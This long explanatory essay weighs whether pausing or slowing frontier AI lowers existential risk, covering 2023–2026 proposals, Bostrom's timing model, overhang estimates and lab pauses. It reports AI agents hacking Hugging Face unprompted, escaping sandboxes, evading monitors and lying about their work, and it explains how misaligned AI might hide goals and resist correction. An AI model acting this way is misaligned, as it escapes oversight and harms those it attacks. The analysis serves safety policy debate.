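# Whether slowing frontier AI reduces existential risk, and how advocates should describe the danger

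## What is being proposed when people ask for AI to be paused or slowed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and, more recently, the companies' own executives have proposed stopping or slowing some of this work. Many of them fear that a future system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Others share that fear but oppose a pause, or campaigning for one, because they expect the attempt to make things worse. People use "pause AI" to mean anything from a two-week wait inside one company to a worldwide ban lasting decades.

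### How AI could be an existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The usual account of how AI could cause this starts with how developers make these systems. They train a system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. So it may pass every test and still pursue something its developers never intended. This is a minor problem while the system is weak, because people can notice the fault, switch the system off and retrain it. But almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes, so a system that can out-plan its overseers has a reason to hide the fault and resist correction, and it might succeed.

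The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has solved alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who says developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

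Estimates of how likely the bad outcome is differ widely, and there is no past frequency to base them on. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, regard loss of control, probably ending in extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They also count misuse by terrorists, war between great powers and a permanent authoritarian regime among the dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes nearly the opposite view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

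Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Zvi quotes, describes a dispute between experts who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilization and experts who see a chance above 90%. Soares belongs to the second camp, and his summary leaves out people who put the risk near zero. Someone at 5% and someone at 95% can still agree that a given pause would lower the risk, or that it would raise it. They will disagree about how much sacrifice and disruption they would accept for a reduction.

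### Four features of a pause

A pause stops a defined part of frontier AI development, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A slowdown lowers the pace of development without stopping it. Understanding a particular proposal requires knowing what would stop or slow, who would have to stop or slow it, how long this would last, and what would end it.

The narrowest proposals restrict only the training of new models, so companies could keep selling existing ones and continue their research. Others extend to deployment, meaning release to customers or use inside the company. Internal use matters because companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Governments could also restrict access to hardware. Frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, so Barnett and Scher look to controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium. The broadest proposals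 would ban the research itself, including work on new training algorithms.

Proposals differ in who would stop. A single company can stop on its own tomorrow, but its rivals need not follow. A national law binds every developer in the country but none abroad. A worldwide stop would cover developers everywhere, but it would require a treaty and a reliable way to check that the parties comply.

Some pauses end on a set date, while others are conditional. A conditional pause starts when a model reaches a measured level of danger and ends when its developer shows that the danger is under control. For example, a regulator might test whether a model can copy itself onto new computers and keep running without human help. If the model completed, say, 80% of the steps, the developer would have to stop making it more capable until they could show that the danger would not arise.

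### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

The best-known request is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. More than 31,000 people have signed it. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of the leading labs signed that statement, which did not call for a pause or any other specific policy.

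The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025 and went much further than the 2023 letter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon alongside the two men named in its headline, which suggests how broad the coalition was. The institute now counts about 134,000 signatures.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a short statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. According to an early tally that Zvi reproduces, which took its staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They made up a much larger share of the companies' senior researchers.

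In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the labs to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing development. Their joint statement, published on the New York State Assembly website (2026), asked the labs to keep cooperating until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability.

The newest proposals date from November 2026. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested common limits that no developer would cross until researchers can better understand and monitor what models do, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei, who had called in September for slower progress, published his principles for a US law the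 same day.

| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs; governments step in if the labs do not act quickly | At least six months | The passage of time, which labs and outside experts use to write shared safety protocols |
| Barnett and Scher, May 2025 | Development and deployment of frontier AI | The whole world | Possibly decades | Justified confidence in the field that work can resume without catastrophe |
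| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | The US government backs an international effort to build the tools for pacing | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a much more capable new model to improve its successor | Developers at or near the frontier, under US law | About 60 to 90 days | The end of the period, unless the regulator extends it |
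| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past an agreed capability threshold | Frontier labs, under shared standards | As long as it takes | Proof of sufficient safeguards, at first that people can still monitor the model |

The row for July 2026 looks empty because the drafters deliberately asked only for a way to slow AI down and left open whether anyone should use it. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and signed, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Zvi made the same distinction. Until the news that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down immediately but supported all the groundwork for doing so later. Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional machinery an "Off Switch" and its use a "Halt".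 They think humanity should build the first even if it has not yet agreed on the second.

The October 2025 statement sets strict conditions for lifting the ban but is vague about nearly everything else. It doesn't specify who would judge whether the required broad scientific consensus exists, or how the ban would be enforced. With experts as far apart as Soares describes, the ban could easily last indefinitely.

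The November proposals are much closer to a conditional pause than to the six-month stop proposed in 2023. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a stop or a pause neither feasible nor desirable and wants a slowdown instead. Besides the waiting period, he wants the law to require risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the access of an employee. The authorities could block the training or release of a model that falls short. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

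OpenAI's version depends on agreement among the labs. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. OpenAI also wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, but Pachocki himself admits that the score is hard to compare between labs.

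None of this had become law by the beginning of December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new statutes and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. The politics may be shifting, though. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes safety legislation as more likely since the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections.

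### Judging a policy, a campaign and a message

People who argue about pausing AI often fail to separate three questions: whether a given pause would be good if it happened, whether campaigning for it is good given what the campaign will actually produce, and which reasons campaigners should give. In all three cases, an action is net-negative if it makes existential catastrophe more likely than it would have been without the action. Today's world is not the baseline, because the situation may be getting worse anyway.

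Some invented numbers show how the answers can come apart. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if no policy passes, 15% under a well-enforced conditional pause, and 22% under a clumsy ban in one country that hands the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. Suppose also that without a campaign nothing passes. A group now campaigns for the conditional pause. Fine print survives badly in public campaigns, so the group has a 10% chance of getting what it asked for, a 40% chance of getting the clumsy ban, and a 50% chance of getting nothing:

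0.10 × 15% + 0.40 × 22% + 0.50 × 20% = 20.3%

The policy is good, and the campaign for it is (slightly) net-negative. Now let the same group give different reasons for the same request, and suppose that these bring in allies who care about the details. The odds become 20% for the conditional pause, 20% for the ban and 60% for nothing:

0.20 × 15% + 0.20 × 22% + 0.60 × 20% = 19.4%

The campaign lowers the risk if it uses that message. This calculation is crude, partly because it leaves out a campaign's direct effects on the labs, such as pushing them towards safety work that looks good to the public instead of work that helps. But it shows why a researcher can, without contradiction, want a conditional pause and oppose a mass movement for it, and why answering the first question doesn't answer the other two.

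In the third question, explicit framing means giving existential risk as a reason for the policy being advocated. Near-term framing means arguing from present or familiar harms such as job loss, harm to children, fraud or misuse. Downplaying means omitting existential risk, or presenting it as smaller or less central than the speaker believes it to be. A campaigner who talks only about jobs is using near-term framing, and is also downplaying if they are deeply worried about extinction, but not if jobs are their main concern.

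The public letters mix different kinds of danger. The 2023 letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside nonhuman minds that might replace us. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement named human extinction in an introductory note, but not in its one-sentence demand for a prohibition. The July 2026 text does not mention extinction. Its strongest phrase is about capabilities that accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate in Washington.

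Soares called the joint statement's wording soft-pedalling. If engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by remarking that better commutes were "not guaranteed". Zvi would also have liked plainer language, but he defends the drafters, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less prominent signatories. Both men think the danger is extreme and want the world to be able to slow down, so they disagree here almost entirely about messaging.

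The signatures at least partly support Zvi's claim. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposes any stop but also signed, and described the letter as the first of its kind to seem reasonable. The letter's wording understates Gao's view but fits viemccoy's fairly well. Gao wasn't hiding his fear, since he published it under his own name, but a legislator who read only the letter would not learn of it.

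## How could slowing AI development lower existential risk?

Slowing AI development lowers existential risk only if safety improves relative to capability. If a slowdown moved the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2032 but the world were just as badly prepared, the slowdown would postpone a catastrophe without making it less likely. People who favour slowing down expect safety to improve relative to capability in four ways: researchers would have longer to work on alignment, governments would have longer to write laws and treaties, developers would feel less pressure to cut corners, and everyone would have longer to learn from accidents.

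A rule that halves the speed of all AI research would do little to help alignment research catch up with AI capabilities, because alignment researchers use the same chips and models as other AI researchers and would slow down equally. The same rule could still help lawmakers catch up, since it would not slow legislatures.

### More time for alignment research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei believes that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human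 psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine.

Amodei gives two reasons for saying so now. The first is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. The second is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. When models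 improve faster, researchers have less time to study each one before a stronger one replaces it.

Amodei would spend the time on alignment, interpretability (working out from a model's internals what it is doing), longer testing and what he calls operational excellence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These would reduce existential risk by different amounts. Running training and security without careless mistakes would prevent many of today's accidents, but it wouldn't help much against a system that understands its overseers and conceals its goals. Interpretability might help if it let a developer find a hidden goal that no behavioural test reveals. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that they would be enough for superintelligence.

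Extra time helps only if researchers can finish the remaining work in that time and if what they learn from the models of 2027 holds for much stronger ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the field is more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Barnett and Scher think it may take decades.

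The value of a short delay therefore depends on how much work remains, which nobody knows. If someone thinks alignment needs between zero and ten more years, with every length equally likely, each extra year within that range adds ten percentage points to their estimate of the chance of finishing in time. For someone who thinks it needs between 20 and 50 years, delaying superintelligence from three years away to five would leave the chance of extinction the same, though the two more years of life for people alive today would be worth having.

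Pessimists can still want a short pause as a step towards a long one. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China's government was determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. The first months of such a pause might achieve almost nothing in the laboratory, so the case for them depends on how likely an agreement is.

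### Laws, races and accidents

Slowing AI development could lower existential risk by helping regulation keep up with the technology. Governments act slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a law can easily take a year or more to draft, pass and bring into force. In four years, AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Legislators may therefore end up regulating models that companies have already replaced.

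Slowing AI development to give governments more time lowers existential risk only if they use it to adopt enforceable rules that cover the most dangerous systems. The early signs are poor. President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but this falls far short of an agreement on the pace of development. A slowdown could also weaken the case for acting, because politicians may turn to other issues if models improve less visibly.

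Competition gives even careful developers a reason to hurry. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its rivals when it finds that its new model sometimes lies about what it has done. Finding the cause would take four months, so the lab would lose its lead. A quick fix in training might stop the lies in tests without removing their cause. Barnett and Scher list racing among the factors that worsen catastrophic risk because it leaves developers less able to be cautious, do alignment research or notice signs of danger.

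A stop that binds every lab removes the penalty for investigating, but one that binds a single lab increases it and may shift frontier work to less careful competitors. So the labs have to slow down together, and each has to be able to tell that the others are doing so. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this, but Zvi finds that neither has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. Amodei also warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and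 would need government support.

The commercial pressure may be weaker than the labs fear, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay to its next model, but Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company published other news that day, including a new algorithm that its models had helped to develop.

Learning from accidents also takes time. After the July attack, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, it had begun releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. With a longer gap between models, a developer could finish such an investigation, and its rivals could copy the fixes,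 before anyone trained a successor.

More time to investigate accidents helps only if people notice and survive them, and only if small failures resemble the large ones that come later. A misaligned system that behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower humans would produce no small accidents to learn from, though more time for interpretability research might still reduce that danger.

### Is early or late time worth more?

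If the world will accept only a year or two of delay, it has to choose when to slow down. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is an argument for slowing down later, when there is more to study. Capable models may also be able to do some of the safety work. OpenAI demonstrated this on a small scale in September by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that confine a program), found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that engineers had tried to isolate. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses.

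People can easily check this kind of work, because an agent that reaches the internet has succeeded. Alignment research rarely produces such a clear result. If an AI doing alignment research reports that it has removed a hidden goal from another model, its overseers need some way to tell whether the goal is gone or only better hidden, and the AI doing the research might itself be misaligned. Lifland calls the companies' plans for accelerating safety research with AI "nebulous". Capable models also accelerate capability research, so a year late in AI development may bring much more progress towards superintelligence than a year early in it.

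Amodei's proposed waiting period would keep a new model out of capability research for 60 to 90 days, while presumably leaving it free for safety research. Lifland's group modelled the effect, assuming generously that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, the rule delayed AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day version, if kept up throughout, delayed the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks. These figures are the middle of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, even the longer waiting period would gain only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless a regulator extended it.

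The main argument for starting early is that diplomacy takes years. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on limiting nuclear weapons in November 1969 and signed their first agreements in May 1972. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997, and it took effect in 2005. If governments wait to open talks until models can automate AI research, they may have only months to reach an agreement. Enforcement may also get harder. Large training projects are hard to hide because they need so many chips, but Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

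Governments can negotiate, track chips and write emergency plans without stopping training early. They can save the stop for when researchers can learn more from it. The risk is that governments wait too long, since nobody knows how much warning there will be.

### Conditional pauses and MIRI's Off Switch

Under a conditional pause, a regulator names a dangerous ability, chooses tests for it and sets the score that triggers the pause. Developers run the tests at intervals during training as well as before release, because companies use models internally before they sell them. The regulator has to set the score well below the level that would be dangerous, because the tests may be weak and users may later find ways to get more out of a model. Once a model reaches that score, its developer stops making it more capable but continues safety work.

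To restart development, the developer has to produce evidence about the danger that set off the pause. If the model can copy itself onto other computers, the developer might show that it cannot escape its environment, that monitors would catch it in time, or that it would not try. Evidence that it would not try is hardest to get, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If an outside judge accepts the evidence, development continues up to the next threshold.

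A pause triggered by a bad test result is easier to accept than an immediate ban, because nobody has to give anything up before that result. It also comes when researchers have stronger models to study and the public has clearer evidence of danger, so political support might last longer. A fixed ban on models above a certain size is simpler to explain and harder to game, but it stops research on models that may be harmless.

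Measurement is the weak point in plans to slow AI development. OpenAI wants to set thresholds partly by perplexity, but Diario TI notes that this score misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block under any rules, because the science of risk assessment is in a poor state. He thinks governments should have the power to block models anyway, but his group would rather limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. In principle, an inspector could check such a limit without deciding whether a model is safe.

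Barnett and Scher want governments to have an Off Switch for frontier AI development. In an emergency, governments could shut down a rogue AI system or a dangerous project, then pause frontier work worldwide for a short period and, if necessary, extend the pause into a moratorium. They would need to know where the advanced chips are and what their owners are using them for. They would also have to protect trained models and secret algorithms from theft, because someone with a stolen model could continue the work without the original developer. Barnett and Scher expect building the switch to take months or more, even if world leaders agreed to it tomorrow.

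Using the switch would begin the Halt, which would last until the field had robust solutions to the technical problems that make powerful AI dangerous. Barnett and Scher admit that nobody yet knows what all those problems are. A developer can end a conditional pause by dealing with one measured danger in one model, but the Halt would end only when the science as a whole had matured enough, which might never happen.

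They compare the Halt with a US government race to superintelligence, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. In their judgement, the risk of losing control is low under the Halt, medium in the standoff and high in the other two cases. They list the difficulty of implementation separately, so the low rating assumes that governments have managed to put the Halt in place. An attempt that failed halfway could turn out very differently. Even under the Halt, they rate the risk of a bad regime entrenching itself as medium, and they concede that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends. They leave open who would develop AI afterwards, though one possibility is a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

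### Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence

Many people alive today would die of old age or disease during a Halt that lasted decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts those deaths against waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

The simplest version of his model counts the years of life that existing people can expect. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy young adult, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy whenever

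(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any p below about 97%.

That inequality compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers p. In a simplified example, the chance of dying in any given year is 1 in 40, p starts at 50%, and research cuts this risk by a tenth of its current value each year. Waiting the first year raises the chance that superintelligence goes well by 5 percentage points. It also loses about 1.25 points, because one person in 40 dies while waiting for something that had a 50% chance of saving them, so waiting is better than building immediately. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. After about nine years, with p near 20%, the gain and loss are both about 2 points, and waiting longer is no longer better than building.

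If research cuts the risk by only 1% of its current value each year, the calculation instead favours building at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The first year of waiting would gain half a point but still lose 1.25. In this model, slow safety progress can therefore be a reason not to pause at all, although people usually cite it as a reason for a longer pause.

Fuller versions of Bostrom's model add discounting of the future, a better quality of life after superintelligence, diminishing value for extra years of life, and more weight for people who are worse off. For many settings, he finds it best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. This fits the argument that extra time is more useful late in development, since safety research should go fastest once researchers have the actual system to work on. He also warns that badly implemented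 pauses could do more harm than good.

One objection to the model is that it counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves out the future lives that extinction would prevent. For anyone who counts those lives, a few decades of delay matter little next to even a small reduction in extinction risk, so it is better to wait for as long as the risk keeps falling by a worthwhile amount. Bostrom restricts the question deliberately, to see what would be best for existing people, but as a result the best date in his model can carry a higher existential risk than a later one. The result also depends on the figure of 1,400 years. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would soon end ageing, or that most people would get the treatment, should conclude that existing people would lose much less by waiting.

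### The company pauses of 2026

No government has yet imposed a pause, but OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the July attack the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

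Meanwhile, OpenAI's engineers strengthened the barriers separating risky work from the internet and the company's other systems. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which strong models use tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI prioritised moving safety and alignment work into the new environments, so for a while the pause favoured safety over capability.

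The repairs were incomplete. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. This wider pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company used the pause to cut its training environments off from the internet and to run the break-out tests with AI agents. OpenAI reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit without its monitors detecting them.

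Two outside safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

The two pauses show that a leading lab can stop valuable work at short notice and make useful repairs before it resumes, but they are weak evidence about existential risk. OpenAI was mostly fixing containment, the safeguards that keep a model from escaping, and a much more capable model might find ways out that OpenAI's current agents cannot. Testing whether agents can escape also doesn't reveal what goals a model would pursue if it did. Finally, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when its repairs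 were good enough, whereas in a conditional pause someone else would judge the evidence.

Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to disclose a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. A selective pause like this might prevent accidents during training with modest disruption. Because Anthropic could continue other training, the pause is poor evidence of what a general slowdown would achieve.

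By early December those pauses were over, but Anthropic had begun another delay, this one not prompted by an incident. The company moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January to improve security and alignment first. Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

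In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is on hold. Both men could be right, since a six-week delay can erase a good part of a company's lead and still barely change the date by which the world has to be ready. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

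## How could slowing AI development raise existential risk?

A delay like Anthropic's would raise existential risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead. A pause could also let hardware and algorithms accumulate, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Safety researchers could lose the chance to learn from new systems. A pause might never end, or might need a government so powerful that nobody could remove it afterwards.

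The AI researcher Nora Belrose made most of these arguments in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She thinks governments are unlikely to manage a global pause that achieves what its advocates want, and she would oppose one even if they could. For the case against even a successful pause, she refers readers to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, from the same online debate. (The Barnett of Barnett and Scher, who want a long moratorium, is a different person.) Both wrote when GPT-4 was the most capable model, and some of their arguments hold up better now than others.

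### Overhang

An overhang is a backlog of unused hardware or algorithms that could produce a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. Belrose points out that most pause proposals leave chip development alone, partly because so many other industries need the same chips. She assumed that the performance a dollar buys would double every two and a half years. It now grows faster. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, an analysis by a research institute that tracks AI progress, a dollar has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Over three years, that comes to

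1.49 × 1.49 × 1.49 ≈ 3.3

If a pause stopped all AI research for three years while chipmakers kept making progress, a developer with an unchanged budget could afterward train a model with 3.3 times as much computing power as before, using the old algorithms.

A narrower pause would stop only the training of models more capable than today's. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and training data in small experiments, so a given amount of computing power would go further each year. Estimates of this yearly gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is nearly a 3× improvement a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about 3×, based on the falling price of running open models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best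 guess is 10×, with a range from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it could be 60×.

If software efficiency improves 3× a year, the same computing power goes 27 times as far after three years. Cheaper chips raise the total jump to about 89×. If software efficiency improves 10× a year, the total jump, including cheaper chips, is about 3,300×.

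These multiples are easier to interpret as months of ordinary progress. The computing power used to train frontier language models grows about 5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Software improves 3× a year, so the combined rate of ordinary progress is 15× a year. At that rate, a jump of 89× takes about 20 months.

| Three-year pause | Gain from cheaper chips | Gain from better software | Combined jump | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
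|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research stops | 3.3× | None | 3.3× | 4–5 months |
| Only training of more capable models stops; software improves 3× a year | 3.3× | 27× | 89× | 20 months |
| Only training of more capable models stops; software improves 10× a year | 3.3× | 1,000× | 3,300× | 25 months |

The size of the jump depends heavily on the software estimate, but the number of months depends on it much less, because faster software progress also speeds up ordinary progress. Even MIRI's figure of 60× gives only about 28 months.

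In the narrower pause, capability stands still for 36 months and then jumps by roughly 20 to 25 months' worth of progress. The pause still leaves developers 11 to 16 months behind where they would otherwise have been, but it also removes most of a period in which each model would have been only a little stronger than the last. The calculation assumes that training budgets stay flat. They now grow 3.5× a year, and if developers kept raising money and buying chips at that rate throughout the pause, they could in principle make up the whole 36 months.

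The size of the jump in capability when a pause ends depends largely on how the rule defines a forbidden model. If the rule limits training runs to the size of today's largest, developers can still use better algorithms as soon as they find them. Capability then keeps rising during the pause, which defeats some of its purpose, but only the 3.3× gain from cheaper chips arrives suddenly at the end.

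The software figures may also not hold during a pause. Ho suspects that much of the measured progress comes from methods that help more in larger training runs. In one experiment he describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A ban on large runs would make such methods harder to discover, because small experiments barely reveal their benefit. If researchers did discover some, those methods would help more than expected once the ban ended.

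### Have other technologies had overhangs?

Jeffrey Heninger, who studies how technologies progress, looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs. In an overhang, something external, such as a war or a ban, halts a technology while its main input keeps improving, and rapid catching up follows. The closest case he found was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them after 1958. From 1963, jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, though it never quite returned to its old trend.

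A reader suggested warships as an example of rapid catch-up after a restriction. A treaty limited battleship building between the world wars, and the United States then built a huge fleet in a few years. Heninger checked and decided that the tonnage figures were too unreliable to use, and that the size of a navy mostly reflects how threatened a country feels.

He offers several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a field that the state has shut down, and the people return slowly. Demand for the input, in this case chips, also falls. AI developers now buy chips in huge quantities. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If such customers stopped buying, chipmakers would have less reason to design better chips or build new factories,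 and the 49% annual rate in the calculation would fall.

That is a good reply to fears about a long, broad pause, but it's much weaker for a short, narrow one, since companies would still need chips to run the models they already sell. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the hardware that could support a jump after three years would already be under construction when the pause began. Heninger may also have found hardly any overhangs because few bans in history have stopped a technology for a fixed period and then ended completely. He still considers a hardware overhang plausible for AI, though not the most likely outcome of a pause.

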